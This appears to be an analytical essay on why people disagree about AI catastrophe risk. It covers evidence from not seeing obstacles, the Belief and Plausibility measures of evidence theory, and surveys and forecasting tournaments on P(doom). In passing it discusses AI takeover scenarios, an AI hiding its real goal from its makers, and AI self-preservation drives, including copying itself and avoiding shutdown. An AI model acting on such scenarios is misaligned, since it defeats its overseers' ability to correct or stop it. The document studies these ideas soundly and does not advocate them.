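| 1% | 1% | 4% |

Only the expert, not the newcomer, passes Wykstra's test. But passing isn't enough for strong evidence, which Wykstra and Perrine define as evidence that could take someone from about even odds to near certainty. Someone who starts at even odds and sees no obstacle can be 99% sure there is none only if they miss no more than about 1% of real obstacles.

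The newcomer's report fails the test but is still some evidence, since it lowered their credence by three points. Wykstra originally said that Rowe's observation was not even weak evidence, but later accepted that this went too far. However, a newcomer who sometimes imagines obstacles may learn nothing from seeing none. If they would report an obstacle 10% of the time whether or not there was one, seeing none should leave their credence at 50%.

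Justin McBrayer objects that the test rejects good evidence. Suppose Holt has a lottery ticket and learns that there are a million tickets. This is an excellent reason to think he will lose, yet he would have learned the same thing if he were about to win. Wykstra and Perrine answer that we should calculate how probable it is that Holt would learn this given that he wins, instead of imagining the situation most like his in which he wins. Suppose Holt first thought it equally likely that his ticket was the only one or one of a million. If he wins, his was almost certainly the only ticket, so the probability that he would learn there were a million is about one in a million, and his evidence easily passes the test.

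The lottery example is relevant to AI because sceptics often point out that earlier technologies frightened people and didn't destroy us. That record would look the same if AI were going to be the exception, but it can still be evidence, as the size of the lottery is for Holt. How strong the evidence is depends on whether AI is similar enough to technologies like looms and railways.

### The same test for the optimist and the pessimist

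If there is an obstacle to AI turning out kind, it probably lies in how training works. A newcomer who has never heard that several goals can produce the same good behaviour would almost certainly miss it, and the chance of missing it may be higher than 90%. A machine learning engineer is much more likely to notice faults that show up in existing systems. But one suspected obstacle is that a capable system would hide its real goal, and even an expert could easily miss that. An engineer's failure to see a problem could therefore be good evidence against ordinary faults but almost no evidence against a hidden goal.

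The pessimist who sees no reason that an AI couldn't take over faces the same question. Obstacles to a takeover would probably come from practical matters such as supply chains, power stations, armies and rival AI systems. Someone can know the argument about goals and optimisation extremely well but very little about any of these. Grace's doubt about how much a lone genius could have done in the Stone Age suggests a possible obstacle of this kind, and it came from thinking about history.

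Pessimists also say that nobody has found a reliable way to control an AI's goals. This isn't strong evidence that no such method exists unless the people who looked would probably have found one by now. That depends on how many people looked, how long they spent and whether they had the right systems to experiment on.

Failing to see an obstacle is stronger evidence that none exists when many people have looked independently. If ten newcomers start with a shared credence of 50% that there is an obstacle, and each would have an independent 90% chance of missing it, the chance that all ten would miss it is 35%. When none of them finds one, their credence should fall to 26%. If they would all miss it for the same reason, ten failures are no more informative than one, and their credence should fall only to 47%.

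People who mostly talk to each other are likely to miss things for the same reason. Van Inwagen thinks this happens in philosophy, where colleagues don't challenge each other's claims about remote possibilities, and everyone becomes more confident. Visser (2019) reports his view that philosophers who think they can conceive of transparent iron "are fooling themselves", because they mistake what they have absorbed from those around them for ordinary good judgement. AI companies and groups that worry about AI could each have this problem but overlook different obstacles.

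Someone who rightly concludes that nothing prevents an outcome still needs a reason to expect it. Nothing prevents most people from taking up the bagpipes, but few do. Suppose that an AI would turn out kind with probability 0.4 if there were no obstacle and 0.05 if there were one. If an obstacle is as likely as not, the chance of a kind AI is 22.5%. After finding no obstacle, the newcomer should raise this to 23.4% and the expert to 34.2%. To raise it much further, they need evidence that training favours kindness. Similarly, a pessimist needs evidence that an AI would try to take over.

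Van Inwagen uses two arguments to show how little a bare possibility can establish. The first is that I could exist without anything material, so I am not material. The second is that I could exist without anything immaterial, so I am material. Someone who relies only on a sense of what is possible has as much reason to accept one as the other. Unlike those two conclusions, "AI could turn out kind" and "AI could take over" can both be true, but neither gives a reason to expect one outcome over the other.

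### What one probability can hide

A listener who sees no reason an outcome couldn't happen may also have no evidence that it will, and a single probability doesn't show this. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests giving separate numbers for the evidence on each side.

He uses the example of a six-sided die when we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports 1/6 confidence that a star will come up, because we know of only one star among the six sides. But a star could be on as many as four sides, the one where we have seen it and the three we haven't seen, which gives 4/6. If we have to state a probability, we might say 1/3, because a third of the sides we have seen have stars.

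Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics known as evidence theory. Belief in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it:

Plausibility of a claim = 1 − Belief that the claim is false

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable, Mrs. Peacock, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. We then have a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, her accusation isn't evidence either way.

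Lohn writes an expert's view of catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for it (C), the evidence against it (N) and ignorance. The probability is C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance, so two experts can both state a probability of 0.25 with very different amounts of ignorance.

| | Belief | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the half-seen die | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
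| Catastrophe, expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Catastrophe, expert who knows very little | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Suppose one expert has a good deal of evidence and thinks most of it points away from catastrophe, while another has almost no evidence and can rule out almost nothing. A policymaker might reasonably want a decision after hearing from the first expert and more research after hearing from the second.

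In these terms, "I don't see why that couldn't happen" is a claim of high Plausibility, which ignorance alone can produce. Someone who knows nothing about AI should assign both a kind AI and a hostile takeover a Plausibility of 1 and a Belief of 0.

What an expert means also affects how we should combine their view with someone else's. Suppose two independent experts put their confidence in catastrophe at 0.15 and 0.2. If the remaining 0.85 and 0.8 represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and a standard method called Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, the same rule gives 0.042, because both experts now have more evidence against catastrophe than for it.

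Lohn shows that two groups that put the probability of catastrophe at 0.001 and 0.25 could both have a Belief in it of 0.0005. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. He presents this as a mathematical possibility. He thinks the Beliefs of two real groups with these probabilities did differ, based on the reasons they gave.

Lohn's formula for converting the three numbers back into a probability leaves out ignorance, so an expert with a Belief of 0.001 and no evidence against catastrophe would get a probability of 1. If we split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the probability for the expert who knows very little rises from 0.25 to 0.499. Lohn concedes that different rules for combining experts can give strange and conflicting results, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

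A Bayesian would reply that decisions need a single number anyway. Suppose a precaution costs $5 and would certainly prevent a loss of $100. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 0.05. Someone who offers only a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997 has not said whether the probability is above or below 0.05. But they will either take the precaution or not, and either way they act as if they had decided which it is.

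The Bayesian can add that using a single probability needn't hide ignorance, because ignorance affects how much the probability will change as we learn more. The half-seen die and a die that we know has two stars both have a 1/3 probability of landing on a star, so a bet on either is worth the same now. But if we look at a fourth side of the half-seen die and keep giving each remaining unknown side a one-third chance of having a star, the probability rises to 44% if we find a star and falls to 28% if we find a blank. It may be worth paying to see that side before betting on the half-seen die, but not before betting on the other, because we already know how many stars it has.

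Behind this dispute is an older one about what probability means. According to Wykstra and Perrine, Richard von Mises restricted probability to events that can repeat indefinitely, while Rudolf Carnap thought it could also measure how well evidence supports a claim about a single event. If von Mises is right, nobody's probability of an AI catastrophe means much. Wykstra and Perrine lean towards Carnap, but admit that it is often hard to say what such a probability describes.

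The Bayesian reply is a stronger objection to replacing probabilities than to Lohn's proposal. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, then ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

### Who has to prove what

The demand for proof also leaves open what people should assume in the meantime. One writer who expects disaster thinks that few machine learning researchers hold a confident, worked-out belief that AI will go well. In this writer's view, they assume by default that it will, and that nobody needs to change anything until there is overwhelming evidence of danger. They may admit to serious worries, but "maybe it will be fine" is enough for them to carry on.

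The writer blames this partly on a confusion about caution, which Yudkowsky illustrated in 2001 with a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes half as many drivers as expected will pay to cross it, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected number will cross, most of them in heavy trucks. A researcher who predicts that AI will have modest effects may sound as careful as the accountant, but someone who builds AI on that prediction isn't being careful in the engineer's sense.

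One reader replied that many researchers doubt that abstract arguments about AI provide any evidence without more direct data. On this view, these researchers don't consider extinction as a possible outcome in the first place, rather than considering it and judging it unlikely. If asked for a probability, they may give a number that doesn't reflect any settled belief. Telling them that they are gambling with the future is unlikely to persuade them, because they don't accept that the arguments have shown there is a risk.

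Sceptics can defend the default by pointing out that anyone can describe a disaster that nobody can rule out, and that a society that had to disprove every such story before doing anything new would never do anything new. They conclude that the burden of proof should fall on people who make novel claims of disaster, which is where Andreessen put it when he asked for extraordinary proof. In Bayesian terms, such a claim starts with a low probability and needs evidence with a high likelihood ratio to raise it.

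Pointing to a low starting probability of disaster is a good reply to someone who claims only that disaster is possible. It is less convincing against someone who has offered an argument, because the low starting probability itself needs support. Disasters are rare among new technologies in general, but a pessimist may think that AI has more in common with the arrival of a more capable species. Similarly, the fact that AlphaGo wasn't dangerous is reassuring only if future systems resemble it in the ways that matter.

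People worried about AI also accept some of the burden of proof. The writer who complained about the default says that extinction would not deserve major attention if it were very unlikely, given how many other threats there are. The case for acting therefore depends on the probability being substantial, and the lack of proof that AI is safe doesn't establish that.

Courts and regulators assign the burden of proof partly according to which mistake would be worse. A prosecutor has to prove guilt, even if most defendants are guilty, because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, even if most new drugs would do little harm. The bridge engineer assigns the burden of proof in the same way.

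With AI, people disagree about the size of the possible losses as well as the probability. In the earlier example, the precaution was worth taking above a probability of 0.05. If slowing AI down would also delay cures for common diseases, so that the precaution caused a loss of 60 instead of 5, it would be worth taking only above 0.6. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a loss of 100 would put the threshold much lower. Bengio was guessing at such thresholds when he suggested that Russell would refuse a remaining risk that LeCun would accept.

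## What surveys and structured debates have found

Bengio's guess assumes that Russell and LeCun both understood the argument and differed over how much risk to accept. If inferential distance explains most of the disagreement about AI, cases like theirs should be unusual. Most people who aren't worried should lack the concepts behind the argument, and they should become more worried once they learn those concepts. Two people who can each state the other's case should also end up closer to agreement.

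These predictions depend on people finding the missing premises persuasive once they learn them. When an explanation doesn't change people's minds, they may have already known the premises, or they may have just learned them and found them unconvincing.

### What AI experts had heard of

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested the first prediction on people who work with AI. (P(doom) is slang for a person's credence in an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey.

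Respondents rated how well they knew four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field describes two clusters in their answers. Respondents who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People with the opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, think that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

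Field found the clusters by checking which beliefs experts tended to hold together. Those correlations would look much the same if experts were spread along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed, so the two clusters of beliefs may not correspond to two separate groups of experts.

Many of the experts didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more.

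People can also have an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% of the experts had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for choosing a model that makes the smallest average error on its training examples. Many of them presumably do this in their work. Similarly, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, although only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. At least some of them had therefore reached something like its conclusion without knowing the term.

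The results still fit the prediction fairly well. People who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those who knew the concept well or fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

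In the conclusion, Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but a correlation of −0.23 is usually considered weak. Squaring it gives 0.05, so familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05.

The correlation also doesn't establish what caused what. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry about AI. But people who already worry have a reason to read about it, and some take jobs in AI safety, where they are very likely to come across the term. Something else could also cause both, such as a taste for abstract arguments or friends who talk about AI risk. Someone who heard the first step of the argument years ago, found it silly and stopped reading would also count as unfamiliar, but in that case doubt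 caused the unfamiliarity.

The safety researchers alone could have produced most of the correlation. Their published averages are consistent with a group of only seven people. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 on average, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If those seven knew instrumental convergence well, the overall correlation would be roughly −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. This estimate relies on a guess about how well the seven knew the concept, though they very probably knew it well.

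Their other answers don't fit the explanation especially well either. The groups nearly agreed about whether self-preservation drives will emerge, with averages of 3.71 for safety researchers and about 3.35 for academics and people in industry. If instrumental convergence were the premise that separates worried experts from unworried ones, they should have differed most on this question. They differed far more about whether we can always turn AI off (1.29 for safety researchers, 2.93 for academics). Some safety researchers may have disliked the wording of the self-preservation statement, which has these drives emerging "spontaneously", but many academics seem to expect that an AI will resist being turned off and that people will manage to turn it off anyway.

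The survey also included a small experiment, which is better suited to finding a cause. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, then asked about the nine statements again. One reading, by Russell, summarised the fears about alignment. The others were Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies; a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and, for comparison, a *WIRED* article on AI that didn't mention extinction.

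Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shifts weren't statistically significant, and the readings had similar effects. This is weak evidence against the idea that supplying concepts changes people's minds. Only 87 participants reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so only a large effect would have been detectable. Each reading also took less than five minutes, and Russell's, which participants liked best, was the only one mainly about the missing premises.

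Field asked what people found most implausible in the readings, and several of the published answers have nothing to do with missing concepts. One expert objected to extending a trend line into the future. Another complained that the reading offered drama and no evidence. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises, but these two seem to have followed the reading and wanted better support for it.

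### An evening at Harvard

A longer explanation seems to have changed people's views more. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised common objections, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what attendees thought before and after.

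Attendees chose from seven ranges to estimate how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered both times, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these 89, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it, and 6 lowered it.

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
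|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people with the most to learn moved furthest, as inferential distance would lead us to expect. The shift also doesn't look like random wavering by people without settled views, because some of the newcomers would then have moved down, and none did.

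The audience's views before the event fit the explanation less well, because familiarity with the arguments had no significant relation to how worried people were. This may reflect who attended more than a flaw in the explanation, since people who go to a talk with that title are probably worried already. The audience's median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

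The newcomers' estimates started level with the experts' but ended up higher. After the event, people with more previous exposure gave lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.25. If the newcomers had merely lacked background, we would expect them to move towards the views of people who had it, not away from them. Perhaps they had learned Soares's argument but not the best replies to it, which have background premises of their own. Kestin raised some of these replies on stage, including the idea that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. He and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to appreciate such points, though only two of the ten experts changed their answers.

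Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for people with little exposure. Nine of those people changed their answers, and all nine went up. The chance of that is 1 in 2^9, or 1 in 512, if up and down were equally likely, and it is certain if anyone who moves will move up. But the study chose the second hypothesis to fit the results, so the ratio could never have come out below 1. It also doesn't show why people moved, and would be just as high if all nine had been trying to please the speaker. The ratio for the experts is 4 to 1, based on two people.

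The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of listening to a confident speaker. The survey was anonymous, which helps a little. Attendees rated their previous exposure only after the event, and someone surprised by the talk might have concluded that they hadn't known much before. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and nobody knows whether they were less impressed. The study's two authors were the speaker and the moderator.

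Nobody tested what the audience had learned, either. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, more than anyone else's, and Kestin and Soares read this as a sign of greater clarity. They may be right, but an hour may also be enough to make an argument sound familiar without making it clear. Italians who heard Spanish were likewise more confident than those who heard Chinese, by more than their accuracy justified. Repeating the evening with an equally persuasive sceptic would be a good test. If newcomers then lowered their estimates by 12 points, that would mainly show that newcomers are easy to persuade.

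### The persuasion tournament and its critics

Unlike those two studies, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had informed people on opposite sides argue with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, bringing together experts on AI and other dangers and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events over a year or two. The institute rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

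*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. They also disagreed about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but less than they did about AI.

Some readers of the results blamed inferential distance, though they didn't use the term. Scott Alexander pointed out in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that many participants had hardly come across the argument about AI before. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb it in a couple of months while also debating a dozen other questions. Others complained that the tournament had too few people who could make the case well, or that participants had stopped taking part before the end.

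### Eight weeks of argument

The institute responded to these complaints by running another study in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and similar specialists whom the institute expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them.

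This time the participants discussed only one subject. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Moderators started discussions on a forum and stepped in when people became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

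The forecasts barely moved, even though the sceptics had time, patient explanations, and experts to ask when they got stuck. This suggests that missing background doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
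| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

At the start, a sceptic at the median would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 333 to reach the concerned group's median. By the end, the ratio had fallen to about 208. If the sceptics' median had stayed at 0.10%, the ratio would have fallen only to 250, so the small rise in their median accounts for at least a third of the narrowing, although their mean forecast fell. The rest came from the concerned group, partly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Six of the group's members lowered their forecasts, and three of those said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often species died out after humans appeared, which sounds like acquiring a premise.

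This study defined existential catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year. A disaster that left a few survivors could therefore have fallen outside the definition. But when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

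In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' summaries of the case for worry included instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and commercial pressure to be careless, all of which the concerned group also listed. One sceptic, writing as a worried person would, complained that sceptics had "no convincing argument as to why instrumental convergence shouldn't be an existential concern". The concerned group correctly reported that sceptics doubt long theoretical arguments and think killing everyone would be very hard. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

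That is a reasonable conclusion, though the summaries did not match perfectly. Sceptics argued that there isn't enough evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon. Neither point is on the study's list of arguments that the concerned group considered the sceptics' best. The survey asked for only three arguments, so the concerned group may have known these two and thought them weak.

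Being able to list an argument is also easier than reasoning with it. Students can recite natural selection and still write that lizards changed because they needed to. After the eight weeks, one sceptic gave as a top argument that AI is just as likely to become benevolent as malevolent. The concerned group's argument is mainly about systems that are neither, and that harm people while pursuing some other goal. A sceptic who had absorbed this might still reject it, but probably wouldn't respond by comparing the odds of benevolence and malevolence. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

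### Where the two groups parted

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four long-term expectations that divide the groups:

- how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than people in every domain that matters
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

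Only the second requires the unfamiliar ideas about optimisation and goals. Anyone can understand the other three without training in AI safety, and someone who has learned everything on the concerned group's reading list can still answer them differently from the group.

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics' median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of important tasks that would still need people. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 and then not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

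This difference in timing explains much of the dispute. The institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

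These are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. Over a thousand years, the groups differ by only ten percentage points. Several sceptics called the risk worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% risk is high. Part of the disagreement is therefore about when the danger would arise, though it can look like one side failing to see it.

The second difference, about goals, still seems to matter a great deal. The concerned group's median probability that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. Killing everyone should be hard in either case, so that difficulty can't account for most of the larger ratio. The groups must disagree about something specific to AI acting on its own, such as whether it would have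 a reason to cause extinction, or would be powerful enough to do it without human help. If the sceptics still lacked any premises after eight weeks, those premises were probably about AI acting on its own.

But forecasts can end up this far apart even when nobody lacks a concept, because differences that would seem ordinary at a single step compound over several. If each of the six steps in the argument for catastrophe has a probability of one third, the result is 0.14%, close to the sceptics' median. If each has a probability of a little over three quarters, the result is 20%.

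Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the long-term risk. They and the institute came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that, for a typical pair from opposite sides, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

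On other questions, people drew opposite lessons from the same event. Ten participants thought catastrophe would be more likely if AI made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, while eight thought it would be less likely. Each side included both sceptics and members of the concerned group. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. On another question, the concerned group would have been considerably reassured if three out of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said this wouldn't change their view at all.

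The study is strong evidence that missing background does not fully explain the disagreement, at least among people like these, but the participants were far from ordinary listeners. All the sceptics had already been through the persuasion tournament and still gave estimates below 1%. Anyone easily persuaded by a better explanation might have changed their mind during those four months and so not qualified. The institute also chose participants for good reasoning and a collaborative manner. We can therefore infer little about people who have never heard of instrumental convergence, and 22 participants are too few for precise estimates. They finished in May 2023, when GPT-4 was a few months old, and the sceptics had said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would affect them more than theory would.

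Adversaries often hold on to their views in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted and 24% that they hadn't, while 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. One respondent objected that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science. Most of these scholars had presumably known their opponents' work for years, so a lack of background is unlikely to explain their disagreements.

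### Trusting the better forecaster

A listener who can't judge the argument might reasonably skip it and trust whichever side has the better forecasting record. By mid-2025, 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so the institute could check how accurate its 169 participants had been.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across that result and three other tests of AI, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

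If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four largely reflect language models improving faster than people expected, so the real figure is much lower. A single result favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. The questions covered how capable AI would become, not what goals it would have, so someone could badly underestimate the speed of progress and still be right that training produces cooperative systems.

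Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters from both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was, so their record so far gives little reason to trust either side. More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

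## Explanations other than missing background

The sceptics who spent eight weeks on the arguments about AI barely changed their forecasts, so something besides missing background must sustain the disagreement. They may distrust long arguments, start from different assumptions, have a motive for their view, or have correctly judged that the argument is bad.

### Distrust of long arguments

A listener can find every step of an argument plausible and still find the conclusion unlikely, as in the earlier example of three premises at 0.6. Each added uncertain step lowers the probability that all the steps hold. If five independent steps each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that they all hold is 0.9^5, or 0.59. If each has a probability of 0.7, it is 0.17.

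The usual reply is that the steps are rarely independent. *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts. In August 2015 he wrote that Donald Trump had to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his chance was at most 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied at best a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities from the start. He knew this in principle, but it is hard to anticipate how much a surprise would change your mind.

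The same could be true of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each of five steps towards catastrophe has a probability of 0.95 if it is hard and 0.45 if it is easy. Each step then has an overall probability of 0.7, but the probability of all five is 0.40, rather than the 0.17 we would get by treating the steps as independent. If the first four steps happen, AI is almost certainly hard to control, and the fifth has a probability of 0.93.

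Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier premises hold, as Carlsmith's do. He mentions another worry, that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that adding premises lowers the result. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% will give any ten-premise argument at most 11%. But he notes that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to be true for its conclusion to hold.

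A conclusion can also be true when one argument for it fails. Carlsmith put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%, and he treats estimates based on his premises as lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. If there were three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.17, the probability of at least one occurring would be 0.43.

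This reply is open to the same abuse, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. A motivated pessimist can always list more routes, just as a motivated sceptic can always list more stages. If ten independent routes each have a probability of 0.1, the probability that at least one occurs is about 0.65. But if all ten require an AI that seeks power, and the probability of that is 0.2, the total can't be more than 0.2.

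The best case for distrusting convincing arguments is in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, where the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters. Alexander found the book obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other cranks, who were about as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted him and each other. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should go with the professors.

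He points out that this is sound Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to a listener as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a convincing argument shouldn't change their credence. A listener who is somewhat better at telling them apart should still update only a little. If they can find no fault in the arguments for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and an argument they can't fault should raise a credence of 5% to about 7%.

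This policy would also have kept people from accepting many strange ideas that turned out to be true. Alexander admits that only people who lack this defence can discover that something basic is wrong. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, so a sceptic who uses this defence has to explain why AI is more like ancient history than like the subjects they reason about for themselves.

A listener who distrusts long arguments should also distrust long reassuring ones. In *Why They Disagree*, pessimistic conclusions rest on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. If the premises are independent and each has a 0.9 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.54 for an argument of the pessimists' average length and 0.56 for one of the optimists'. Length alone therefore gives almost no reason to prefer the optimists. This objection doesn't apply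 to someone who has no view and isn't persuaded by either side.

The natural remedy for inferential distance is to supply the missing premises. If the problem is distrust, this makes it worse, because each added premise makes the argument longer.

### Different starting points

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. A prior is a person's credence before they receive the evidence in question. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

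In Aumann's example, two people treat every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. The one who got heads should then give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the other should give it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Working this out is harder if they don't know how many tosses the other had, because three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3. They would then have to keep exchanging revised numbers until they matched, which the theorem implies they would.

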